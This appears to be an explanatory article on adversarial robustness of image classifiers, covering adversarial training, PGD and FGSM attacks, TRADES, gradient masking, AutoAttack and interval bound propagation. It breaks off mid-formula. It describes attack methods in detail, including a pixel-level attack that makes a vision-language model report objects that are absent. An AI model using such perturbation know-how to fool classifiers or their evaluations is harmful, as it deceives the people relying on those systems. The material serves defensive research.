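# Certified robustness and adversarial training when the defender knows the attacker's perturbation function

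## What does it mean to know the attacker's perturbation function?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls making such inputs an evasion attack, and its history of the field includes attacks on linear spam filters from 2004. Research on attacks against neural networks grew rapidly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

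Most defences against these attacks are either certified defences or adversarial training. Certified defences use a mathematical description of the changes an attacker can make to prove that none of them can alter the prediction. Adversarial training attacks the network as it learns and trains it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Both need an assumption about what the attacker can do, usually that the defender knows this exactly.

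Tiny changes to an image can have large effects because it has so many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear model, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its coordinates. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If ε is 0.01 and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, the score changes by 0.01 with ten coordinates and by 100 with 100,000. On real photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

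Newer systems have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, by changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. In 38.2% of 469 image pairs, the model then named the attacker's chosen object, answered that it was present and answered that the real object was absent.

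### The game between learner and attacker

Dai and Mittal (2022), in *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the contest as a game with a fixed order of play. The learner moves first and chooses a learning algorithm A. The attacker, who may know A, then chooses a perturbation function P. This is a procedure that takes an input x, its true label y and a classifier h, and returns an altered input P(x, y, h). The learner trains h = A(D, K) from training data D and a knowledge set K, which holds whatever the learner knows about the attacker. At test time h receives P(x, y, h) in place of x, and the learner wins if the average loss on these altered inputs is small. (The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse.)

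Because P takes h as an argument, the attacker can tailor each change to the finished classifier. This allows what NIST calls a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. Dai and Mittal's taxonomy instead concerns how much the learner knows about the attacker.

Their example of a perturbation function is

P(x, y, h) = the x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < 0.5 that maximises the loss ℓ(h(x′), y).

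In the formula, the condition on x′ defines the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of x that the attacker may produce. The maximisation determines which of these the attacker picks.

Most research takes the perturbation set to be a norm ball, the set of points within some radius ε of x, with distance measured by the chosen norm. An ℓ∞ ball limits the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes. The two can permit very different changes. A small colour image from the benchmark CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, here scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them at once, for a total Euclidean length of up to 1.74, far outside Dai and Mittal's ℓ2 ball. But their ℓ2 ball lets the attacker shift one coordinate by nearly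 half the brightness range while barely changing the rest, which the ℓ∞ ball forbids.

Under full knowledge, K contains P itself, and the learner has unlimited access to it. Dai and Mittal put most existing defences in this category and distinguish two ways of using P. Certified methods such as interval bound propagation and randomized smoothing use its mathematical form. Adversarial training only needs to query P for its output on any input and any classifier, so the learner doesn't have to know the formula.

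Under partial knowledge, K contains only approximations of P. For example, a defender may be sure that the attacker's changes must be invisible to people but have no formula for invisibility.

Knowing "P's mathematical form" could mean knowing the perturbation set or knowing the attacker's rule for choosing within it. A proof that covers the whole set does not depend on that rule, so it holds against every attacker who stays inside the set, including one with a better search method than any yet published. Queries return the choices of one particular procedure, so which procedure the learner can query matters a great deal for adversarial training but hardly at all for a certificate.

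### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the game into the optimisation problem that most later work shares. Write θ for the network's parameters, S(x) for the perturbation set around x, and L for the loss. The learner looks for

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

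The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss, and training performs the outer minimization. If training brings the worst-case loss on an example x close to zero, no input in S(x) fools the network, whatever search method the attacker uses.

An average over the ball would be far easier to estimate than a maximum, but it gives little protection. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push the sum in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on handwritten digits with random shifts of ±ε on every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise.

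### Why the worst case is hard to find

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign rule described above solves the inner maximum exactly, giving the attacker's best move in the ℓ∞ ball. Neural networks are harder because they place nonlinear units between the input and the scores. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes linear again, and standard linear programming can find the worst input for that pattern. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns per network.

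A cleverer method might avoid the enumeration, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves any NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

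The proof builds a neural network from a 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all c clauses in a list, each of the form "this or that or the other". *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) constructs a small ReLU network M that takes an assignment as an input of zeros and ones and outputs the number of clauses it satisfies. A fractional input never gives a higher output than the assignment it rounds to, and the input with every coordinate at ½ gives an output of 0.

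A classifier can be built with margin c − ½ − M(x), where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The input is the midpoint, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to ½. The classifier gets the unaltered input right, because the margin there is c − ½. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the attacker can move to it and lower the margin to −½. If none does, M never exceeds c − 1, so the margin never falls below ½. Deciding whether the classifier is robust at this one input is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

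Sälzer and Lange show that exact verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for one type of norm ball, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to come within a factor of about ln n of the smallest successful perturbation in a network of n neurons, unless P = NP. Adding random noise to the weights to escape contrived cases does not make exact verification easy either. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, rules out an exact verifier that is fast on average over such noise for every starting network, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

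None of this means that the worst case must take exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis made that stronger claim for 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. 3-SAT remains NP-complete, and verification practice has not changed. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

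Hardness results also don't rule out verifying particular networks. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks because their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that verifying harder cases within a reasonable computing budget often remains infeasible.

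A defender can know the perturbation set exactly and still be unable to compute the attacker's best perturbation. Dai and Mittal's formula for P defines that perturbation but gives no practical way to find it. In practice, adversarial training approximates P, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in small steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. If the real attacker also runs PGD with the same settings, the defender has trained against the true P, but an attacker with a better search method can find stronger perturbations than those used in training.

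### Bounds on either side of the worst case

What a defender can compute lies on either side of the worst-case loss. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, set out the relation, which holds for any network and any perturbation set:

loss at an input that an attack has found ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from a sound bound.

The left inequality holds because the attack's input belongs to the set, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the set. The right one holds because the verifier computes the loss from a proven lower bound on the margin. A bound or verifier is sound if it never declares a vulnerable input robust. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the attack's input, while certified training minimises the verifier's upper bound on the loss, or a close substitute.

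A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but failed attacks don't prove that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A positive lower bound on the margin does prove robustness. If the bound is negative, the input may still be robust, because the bound may be loose.

Accuracy figures inherit this structure. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated set of attacks, and certified accuracy is the share for which it is right and a verifier has proved robustness over the whole perturbation set. True robust accuracy, which nobody can usually compute, lies between the last two:

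certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean.

True robust accuracy lies between certified and empirical accuracy, and the gap between those two varies widely. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. A network trained with interval bounds had 67.49% clean, 56.10% empirical and 55.99% certified accuracy, a gap of about a tenth of a percentage point. For a PGD-trained network the figures were 88.67%, 72.41% and roughly zero. The last figure is weak evidence about that network's true robustness, because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and a time-out doesn't show that an attack exists.

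### A network small enough to solve by hand

Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. With two of them, pencil and paper will do. Take a classifier with two inputs and the margin

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and let the attacker start from (0, 0) and move each coordinate by at most ε, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. At the start both ReLUs are zero and the margin is 2.5. The attacker wants the sum of the two ReLUs to be as large as possible, and there are four on-off patterns to check:

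- With both on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε.
- With only the first on, it is x₁ + x₂, again at most 2ε.
- With only the second on, it is x₁ − x₂, also at most 2ε.
- With both off, it is 0.

The attacker reaches 2ε by setting x₁ = ε with any permitted x₂, because x₂ then cancels. The true minimum margin is therefore 2.5 − 2ε. At ε = 1 it is 0.5, so the prediction holds everywhere in the ball. It reaches zero at ε = 1.25, so the input is robust at every smaller radius.

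This example illustrates the inequalities with ε = 1 and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin m rises. An attack that stops early at (0.5, 0) finds a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. The worst-case margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. A sound verifier's lower bound on the margin is therefore at most 0.5, and its upper bound on the loss is at least 0.47. If its margin bound is below zero, the verifier fails to certify the input even though the input is robust.

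## How does adversarial training learn from queries to the attack?

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current network and training it on the resulting examples. Mądry and colleagues gave the procedure its standard form, which uses PGD as the attack.

### The training loop

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel channel change by up to ε = 8/255. One round of training on an image x with label y goes as follows:

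1. **Random start.** Pick a random point x′ in the ℓ∞ ball around x.
2. **Signed gradient step.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its signs give the direction in which each coordinate must move to raise the loss. Move every coordinate by α = 2/255 in that direction.
3. **Projection.** If a coordinate now differs from its original value by more than ε, set it to the nearest permitted value.
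4. **Repetition.** Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. **Weight update.** Treat the final x′ as an ordinary training example with label y, and take a gradient-descent step on the weights θ to lower L(θ, x′, y).

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ),

where the gradient is with respect to x′ and Π is the projection onto the perturbation set S(x).

The weight update uses only x′ and y, so a defender with query access could replace the first four steps with a call to P(x, y, h) and train on the x′ it returns.

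P doesn't have to be differentiable, because the update treats x′ as fixed even though changing the weights would also change P's output. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and x′ is the worst input in the set. A small weight change that lowers the loss at x′ then also lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD only approximates the worst input, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on altered inputs still fell steadily.

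The defender must keep querying throughout training, because examples made against earlier weights become outdated. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report in *Fast is better than free* that the original CIFAR-10 training run took 205 passes through the data. With 50,000 training images, that makes about 10 million altered images, each requiring seven gradient computations.

The resulting network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step version.

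### When PGD misses the worst case

PGD is a good substitute for P only when it gets close to the worst input. The two-ReLU network from the previous section shows how it can fail. Its margin is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and with ε = 1 the lowest margin in the ball is 0.5.

Suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1) with a step size of 0.25. Both ReLUs are active, so raising x₁ lowers the margin and changing x₂ has no effect. PGD moves x₁ to 0.45, 0.7, 0.95 and then 1.2, which the projection cuts back to 1. At (1, 0.1) the margin is 2.5 − 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.5, which is the true minimum.

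Now suppose PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.2). The two sums are −0.3 and −0.7, so both ReLUs output zero and the margin is constant around this point. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD never moves and returns a margin of 2.5. A defender who trained on this point would see a loss of 0.08, while the worst-case loss is 0.47.

The flat region covers a quarter of the ball, and PGD reaches 0.5 from anywhere else if it takes enough steps. Ten random starts would therefore all fail about once in a million runs. But an attack that starts from the unaltered input (0, 0) would fail every time, because standard software sets a ReLU's slope to zero when its input is zero.

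Real networks have far more complicated loss surfaces. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

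### Training on a single step

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies Goodfellow and colleagues' sign rule to a neural network. It takes one step of size ε from the unaltered input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y)).

If the loss were linear across the ball, this would be the worst input. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, training on FGSM examples gave no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on the starting point and the length of the step. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with several attacks, then tested each version at ε = 8/255 with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts:

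| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called the failure behind the two zeros catastrophic overfitting. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that robustness to PGD can collapse within a single pass through the data. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly at the same time. A defender who monitors only FGSM, the training attack, would therefore think the training was working.

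A single-step attack uses the gradient at only one point. The network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by distorting the loss surface so that this gradient no longer leads to damaging inputs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to this distortion. The attack then returns harmless examples, and training on them does not make the network robust to the harmful ones elsewhere in the ball.

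It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it adds variety, because a full step from the unaltered image changes a coordinate by ε or not at all, so the network never trains on changes in between. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reached the same robustness without randomness by shortening the step to about 7/255, roughly the typical size of the changes that Wong and colleagues' recipe produces. This suggests that the length of the perturbation matters more than its variety. The drawback of a shorter step is that the training examples come from a smaller ball than the one the attacker can use.

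Other remedies keep the full step. One adds a penalty that keeps gradients at different points in the ball aligned, which can make training as slow as with a multi-step attack. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) describes another, which uses extra forward passes to choose the step size for each example. Defenders can also test the network with PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy collapses. In Wong and colleagues' first failed run, stopping early recovered 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% clean accuracy. Certified bounds can also prevent the collapse. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer single-step methods overcome the problem.

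### Robust overfitting

Multi-step PGD usually avoids this sudden collapse, but long training still causes gradual overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that after a certain point the loss on altered training images keeps falling while the loss on altered test images rises. The attack still works in this case, but the network learns to resist it around the training images in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

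The remedy is early stopping, which keeps a version of the network from earlier in training. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, it cut the error rate on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping alone, Mądry and colleagues' original method matched the best methods of 2020.

Even if the defender's perturbation function P is exactly the attacker's, training only shows how P alters the training images, so more queries to the same attack don't always help.

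### TRADES

Standard adversarial training never asks directly for good performance on unaltered inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They split the error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary.

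The two parts can conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' example, inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

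Their method, TRADES, looks for

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities. The first term penalises mistakes on the unaltered input. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on x and on the altered input x′, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. A common version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, for the second term, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out.

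TRADES also uses PGD to search for x′. Mądry and colleagues search for an input with a high loss on the correct label, whereas TRADES searches for the input whose output differs most from f(x). At x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues start the search from x plus a little random noise.

They measured the trade-off by training a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different values of the weight 1/λ. At 1/λ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy, measured under 20-step PGD, was 26.53%. At 1/λ = 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 1/λ = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. The last increase in 1/λ raised robust accuracy by about six points and lowered clean accuracy by about five.

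Because the second term contains no label, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. One weakness is that under certain settings a TRADES network also misleads gradient-based attacks, as shown in later work by Li and colleagues cited in *Auto-ART* (2026).

### How defences hid their gradients

A gradient-based attack can fail on a network that isn't robust. If the attacker of the earlier two-ReLU network can instead move each coordinate by up to 2, the lowest margin becomes 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The input is therefore vulnerable, and PGD starting from (0.2, 0.1) finds the successful attack.

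Multiplying the margin by 1,000 changes no predictions, and the same attack would still succeed. But the margin at the starting point becomes 2,100, and the gradient of the logistic loss is then proportional to about e^(−2100). A computer rounds this to zero, so PGD doesn't move and the input appears robust.

Researchers call this gradient masking. *REGroup* (2020) distinguishes defences that make the gradient very small, remove it or add noise to it. Many published defences depended on one of these effects. Zhang and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven such defences from a single 2018 conference, and that four of these were left with accuracies between 0% and 9% on CIFAR-10.

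### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test called AutoAttack to catch such failures. It combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when too few of them raise the loss, and then continues from the best point so far.
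- **APGD-DLR** uses a different loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so that trick no longer works.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so hidden gradients don't affect it.

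Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 31.4% to zero.

Using a mix of attacks mattered because one attack could fail where another succeeded. On one model with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no successful attacks, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%. On another model, accuracy under APGD was 79.67% with the usual loss and 41.16% with the new one.

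AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so it can miss a weakness specific to one of them. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. For example, if a component blocks the gradient, the attacker can use the real component to compute the network's output and a simple substitute to compute gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) tested its own defence this way and also compared the computed gradients with estimates from small changes to the input. Neither check found gradient masking.

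Comparing accuracy under weak and strong attacks can also reveal gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack rise and fall together for models with useful gradients. The models that departed from this pattern were the ones that masked their gradients.

### What a surviving score shows

Like any empirical robust accuracy, a score under AutoAttack is only an upper estimate of the true figure.

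In the few cases where researchers could check, robust accuracy measured with strong attacks was close to the true value. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits for which a verifier had proved at least 93.32% robust accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, at most 0.64 points above the true value. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on two small digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1. The classifier trained with PGD had 97.66% accuracy under a PGD attack, and the solver proved 96.7% robust accuracy. For the classifier trained with single-step attacks, the figures were 97.53% and 96.8%.

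These checks are reassuring about the attacks, but they cover only small networks on an easy task. The solver was already too slow at a radius of 0.3, and Wong and colleagues could not apply it to networks trained on larger datasets.

For larger networks, the evidence comes from attempts to break them, which adversarial training has withstood better than most other defences. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. PGD had missed some successful attacks on these networks, but far fewer than it missed on defences that masked their gradients.

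A network can also be less robust on some images than its average suggests. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones near a decision boundary. After adversarial training, they looked for small changes to these images that would make the network predict the correct label. They succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, while an ordinary targeted attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images.

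The 91.10% shows that a network with a respectable average can have very fragile predictions at particular points. The comparison is uneven, though, because the attack on the mislabelled images pushes the network towards the label that fits the picture, so the figure does not estimate how often attacks on ordinary inputs succeed.

### Records and the cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The table gives the top entry in each category and the average clean accuracy lost, counting only models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an undefended model with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

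| Benchmark and radius | Defended models | Top entry, clean | Top entry, AutoAttack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

The averages for the second and third rows come from only nine and ten models, respectively. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ ball, 41 models had an exact match, and their losses ranged from 2.18 to 15.76 points.

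The top CIFAR-10 model in the first row is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5%. How much accuracy this model lost to adversarial training is unknown, because nobody has published the undefended accuracy of its architecture, WideResNet-94-16. (The numbers give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic version.) For the similar WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel substitutes the undefended accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34%. The top model is 1.7 points below that figure, but an undefended network of its own size might well be more accurate than the small one, which would make the true loss larger.

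Much of the progress has come with larger networks and more data. A robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary because it has to keep the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each image on the correct side, not just the image itself. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Small networks still lag far behind. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists AutoAttack accuracies of 49.40% and 50.09% for two established methods on an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

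Extra data helped as early as 2020. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests that year, with 59.53% robust accuracy, had used additional training images. About a quarter of the models in Bunzel's first category use data from outside the standard training set. It is hard to separate the effects of model size, data and training method in such comparisons because the leading models usually differ from older ones in all three.

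Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the 75.28% record in *MeanSparse* by modifying a network that was already trained. They added a filter before each activation function that replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel ranks the modified network first on CIFAR-10, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a network with the same architecture, which it credits to Bartoldson and colleagues.

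The filter also blocks gradients, since small changes to a value near the average no longer affect the output. Amini and colleagues apply it only after training because it would stop the network from learning. Part of the 1.57-point gain could therefore be gradient masking. This is less of a concern because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. Amini and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, though on the much smaller ResNet-18. No outside attack is known to lower the record model's score, and no higher score is known. If masking explained the whole gain, the record would fall back to about 73.71%.

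## How does interval bound propagation prove robustness?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every input in the perturbation set. It works from the first layer to the last and ends with a lower bound on the margin, which proves robustness if it is positive. IBP uses the network's weights and the shape of the perturbation set but never runs an attack.

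Attacks can miss weaknesses in trained networks as well as in toy examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small classifier of handwritten digits using PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The attack failed to change the classification of one image of an eight, but an exhaustive search then found a perturbation within that radius that caused the image to be classified as a two.

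De Palma and colleagues trace the arithmetic behind IBP to work by Sunaga in 1958 and Moore in 1966. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced it to the training of robust networks in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018), and Gowal and colleagues made it work well enough to beat more sophisticated methods.

### The interval rules

Most layers of a network are affine, meaning that they compute Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a vector b. Suppose that each input coordinate xᵢ lies within rᵢ of some centre cᵢ, so that xᵢ = cᵢ + dᵢ with |dᵢ| ≤ rᵢ. Output j of the layer is then

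(Wc + b)ⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ dᵢ.

The sum is largest when every dᵢ has size rᵢ and the same sign as its weight, which gives Σᵢ |Wⱼᵢ| rᵢ. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. The outputs therefore have

centre Wc + b and half-width |W| r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. For the first layer, the ℓ∞ ball around an input x has centre x and half-width ε in every coordinate. Each output can therefore move by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights, exactly as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a linear model.

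The ReLU rule is simpler. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, it turns a range from l to u into a range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). A range from −2 to 3, for example, becomes 0 to 3.

Applying the two rules layer by layer carries the ranges through the whole network. Each affine layer needs two matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the half-widths, so computing the bound takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

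### From ranges to a training loss

Gowal and colleagues bound the margin between the correct class and another class by merging the subtraction of their scores into the last affine layer and bounding the difference directly. When both scores depend on the same neuron, this bound is tighter than the one obtained by subtracting the other class's highest possible score from the correct class's lowest. For example, if a neuron h lies between 1 and 2, and the correct class scores 3h and the other 2h, subtracting the separate bounds gives 3 − 4 = −1, but the difference is h, which is at least 1.

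This gives a lower bound mᵢ on the margin over each wrong class i. The training loss puts these bounds into the usual cross-entropy formula:

bounded loss = ln(1 + Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ)).

IBP training minimises this upper bound on the worst-case loss. With two classes, the bound is the logistic loss from the earlier examples. Every step is differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network to improve its bounds.

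### What intervals forget

The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections has the margin

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to ε from (0, 0). In the first layer, both sums have centre 0 and half-width 2ε. After the ReLUs, both ranges run from 0 to 2ε. The lower bound on the margin is therefore

2.5 − 2ε − 2ε = 2.5 − 4ε.

At ε = 1, the interval lower bound on the margin is −1.5, while the true lowest margin is 0.5. The loss computed from that bound is 1.70, and the true worst-case loss is 0.47. Interval bound propagation can prove robustness only for radii below 0.625, half the true limit of 1.25.

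Neither range is too wide on its own. But x₁ + x₂ reaches 2ε only when x₂ = ε, and x₁ − x₂ reaches 2ε only when x₂ = −ε, so no single input produces both. The calculation keeps a separate range for each sum and does not record that they share inputs, so it has to allow for a combination that no input produces. This can happen at every layer of a deep network, and the errors can compound.

### How training makes loose bounds usable

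A network can become easier to verify without becoming more robust. Let the two hidden sums be x₁ + ax₂ and x₁ − ax₂, with a between 0 and 1. The true lowest margin is 2.5 − 2ε for every a, but the interval bound is 2.5 − 2(1 + a)ε. Training on the loss computed from this bound therefore pushes a towards zero, where the bound becomes exact.

The drawback of a = 0 is that the network ignores x₂, which may carry information about the correct class. Gowal and colleagues saw a similar effect in real networks, whose first-layer filters became very sparse. They concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, so larger models are preferable.

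Their trained networks had fairly tight bounds. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of test images, and a solver that needs far more computation but can give exact answers raised this only to 32.04%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, with intervals certifying 44.12% and the solver 50.02%. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports, from correspondence with Gowal and colleagues, that the 31.56% result used an extra adversarial (PGD) loss during training, and that intervals certified only 26.48% without it.

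Getting a network to this state takes care, because the bounds of an untrained network are so loose that they give little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimise

κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · bounded loss,

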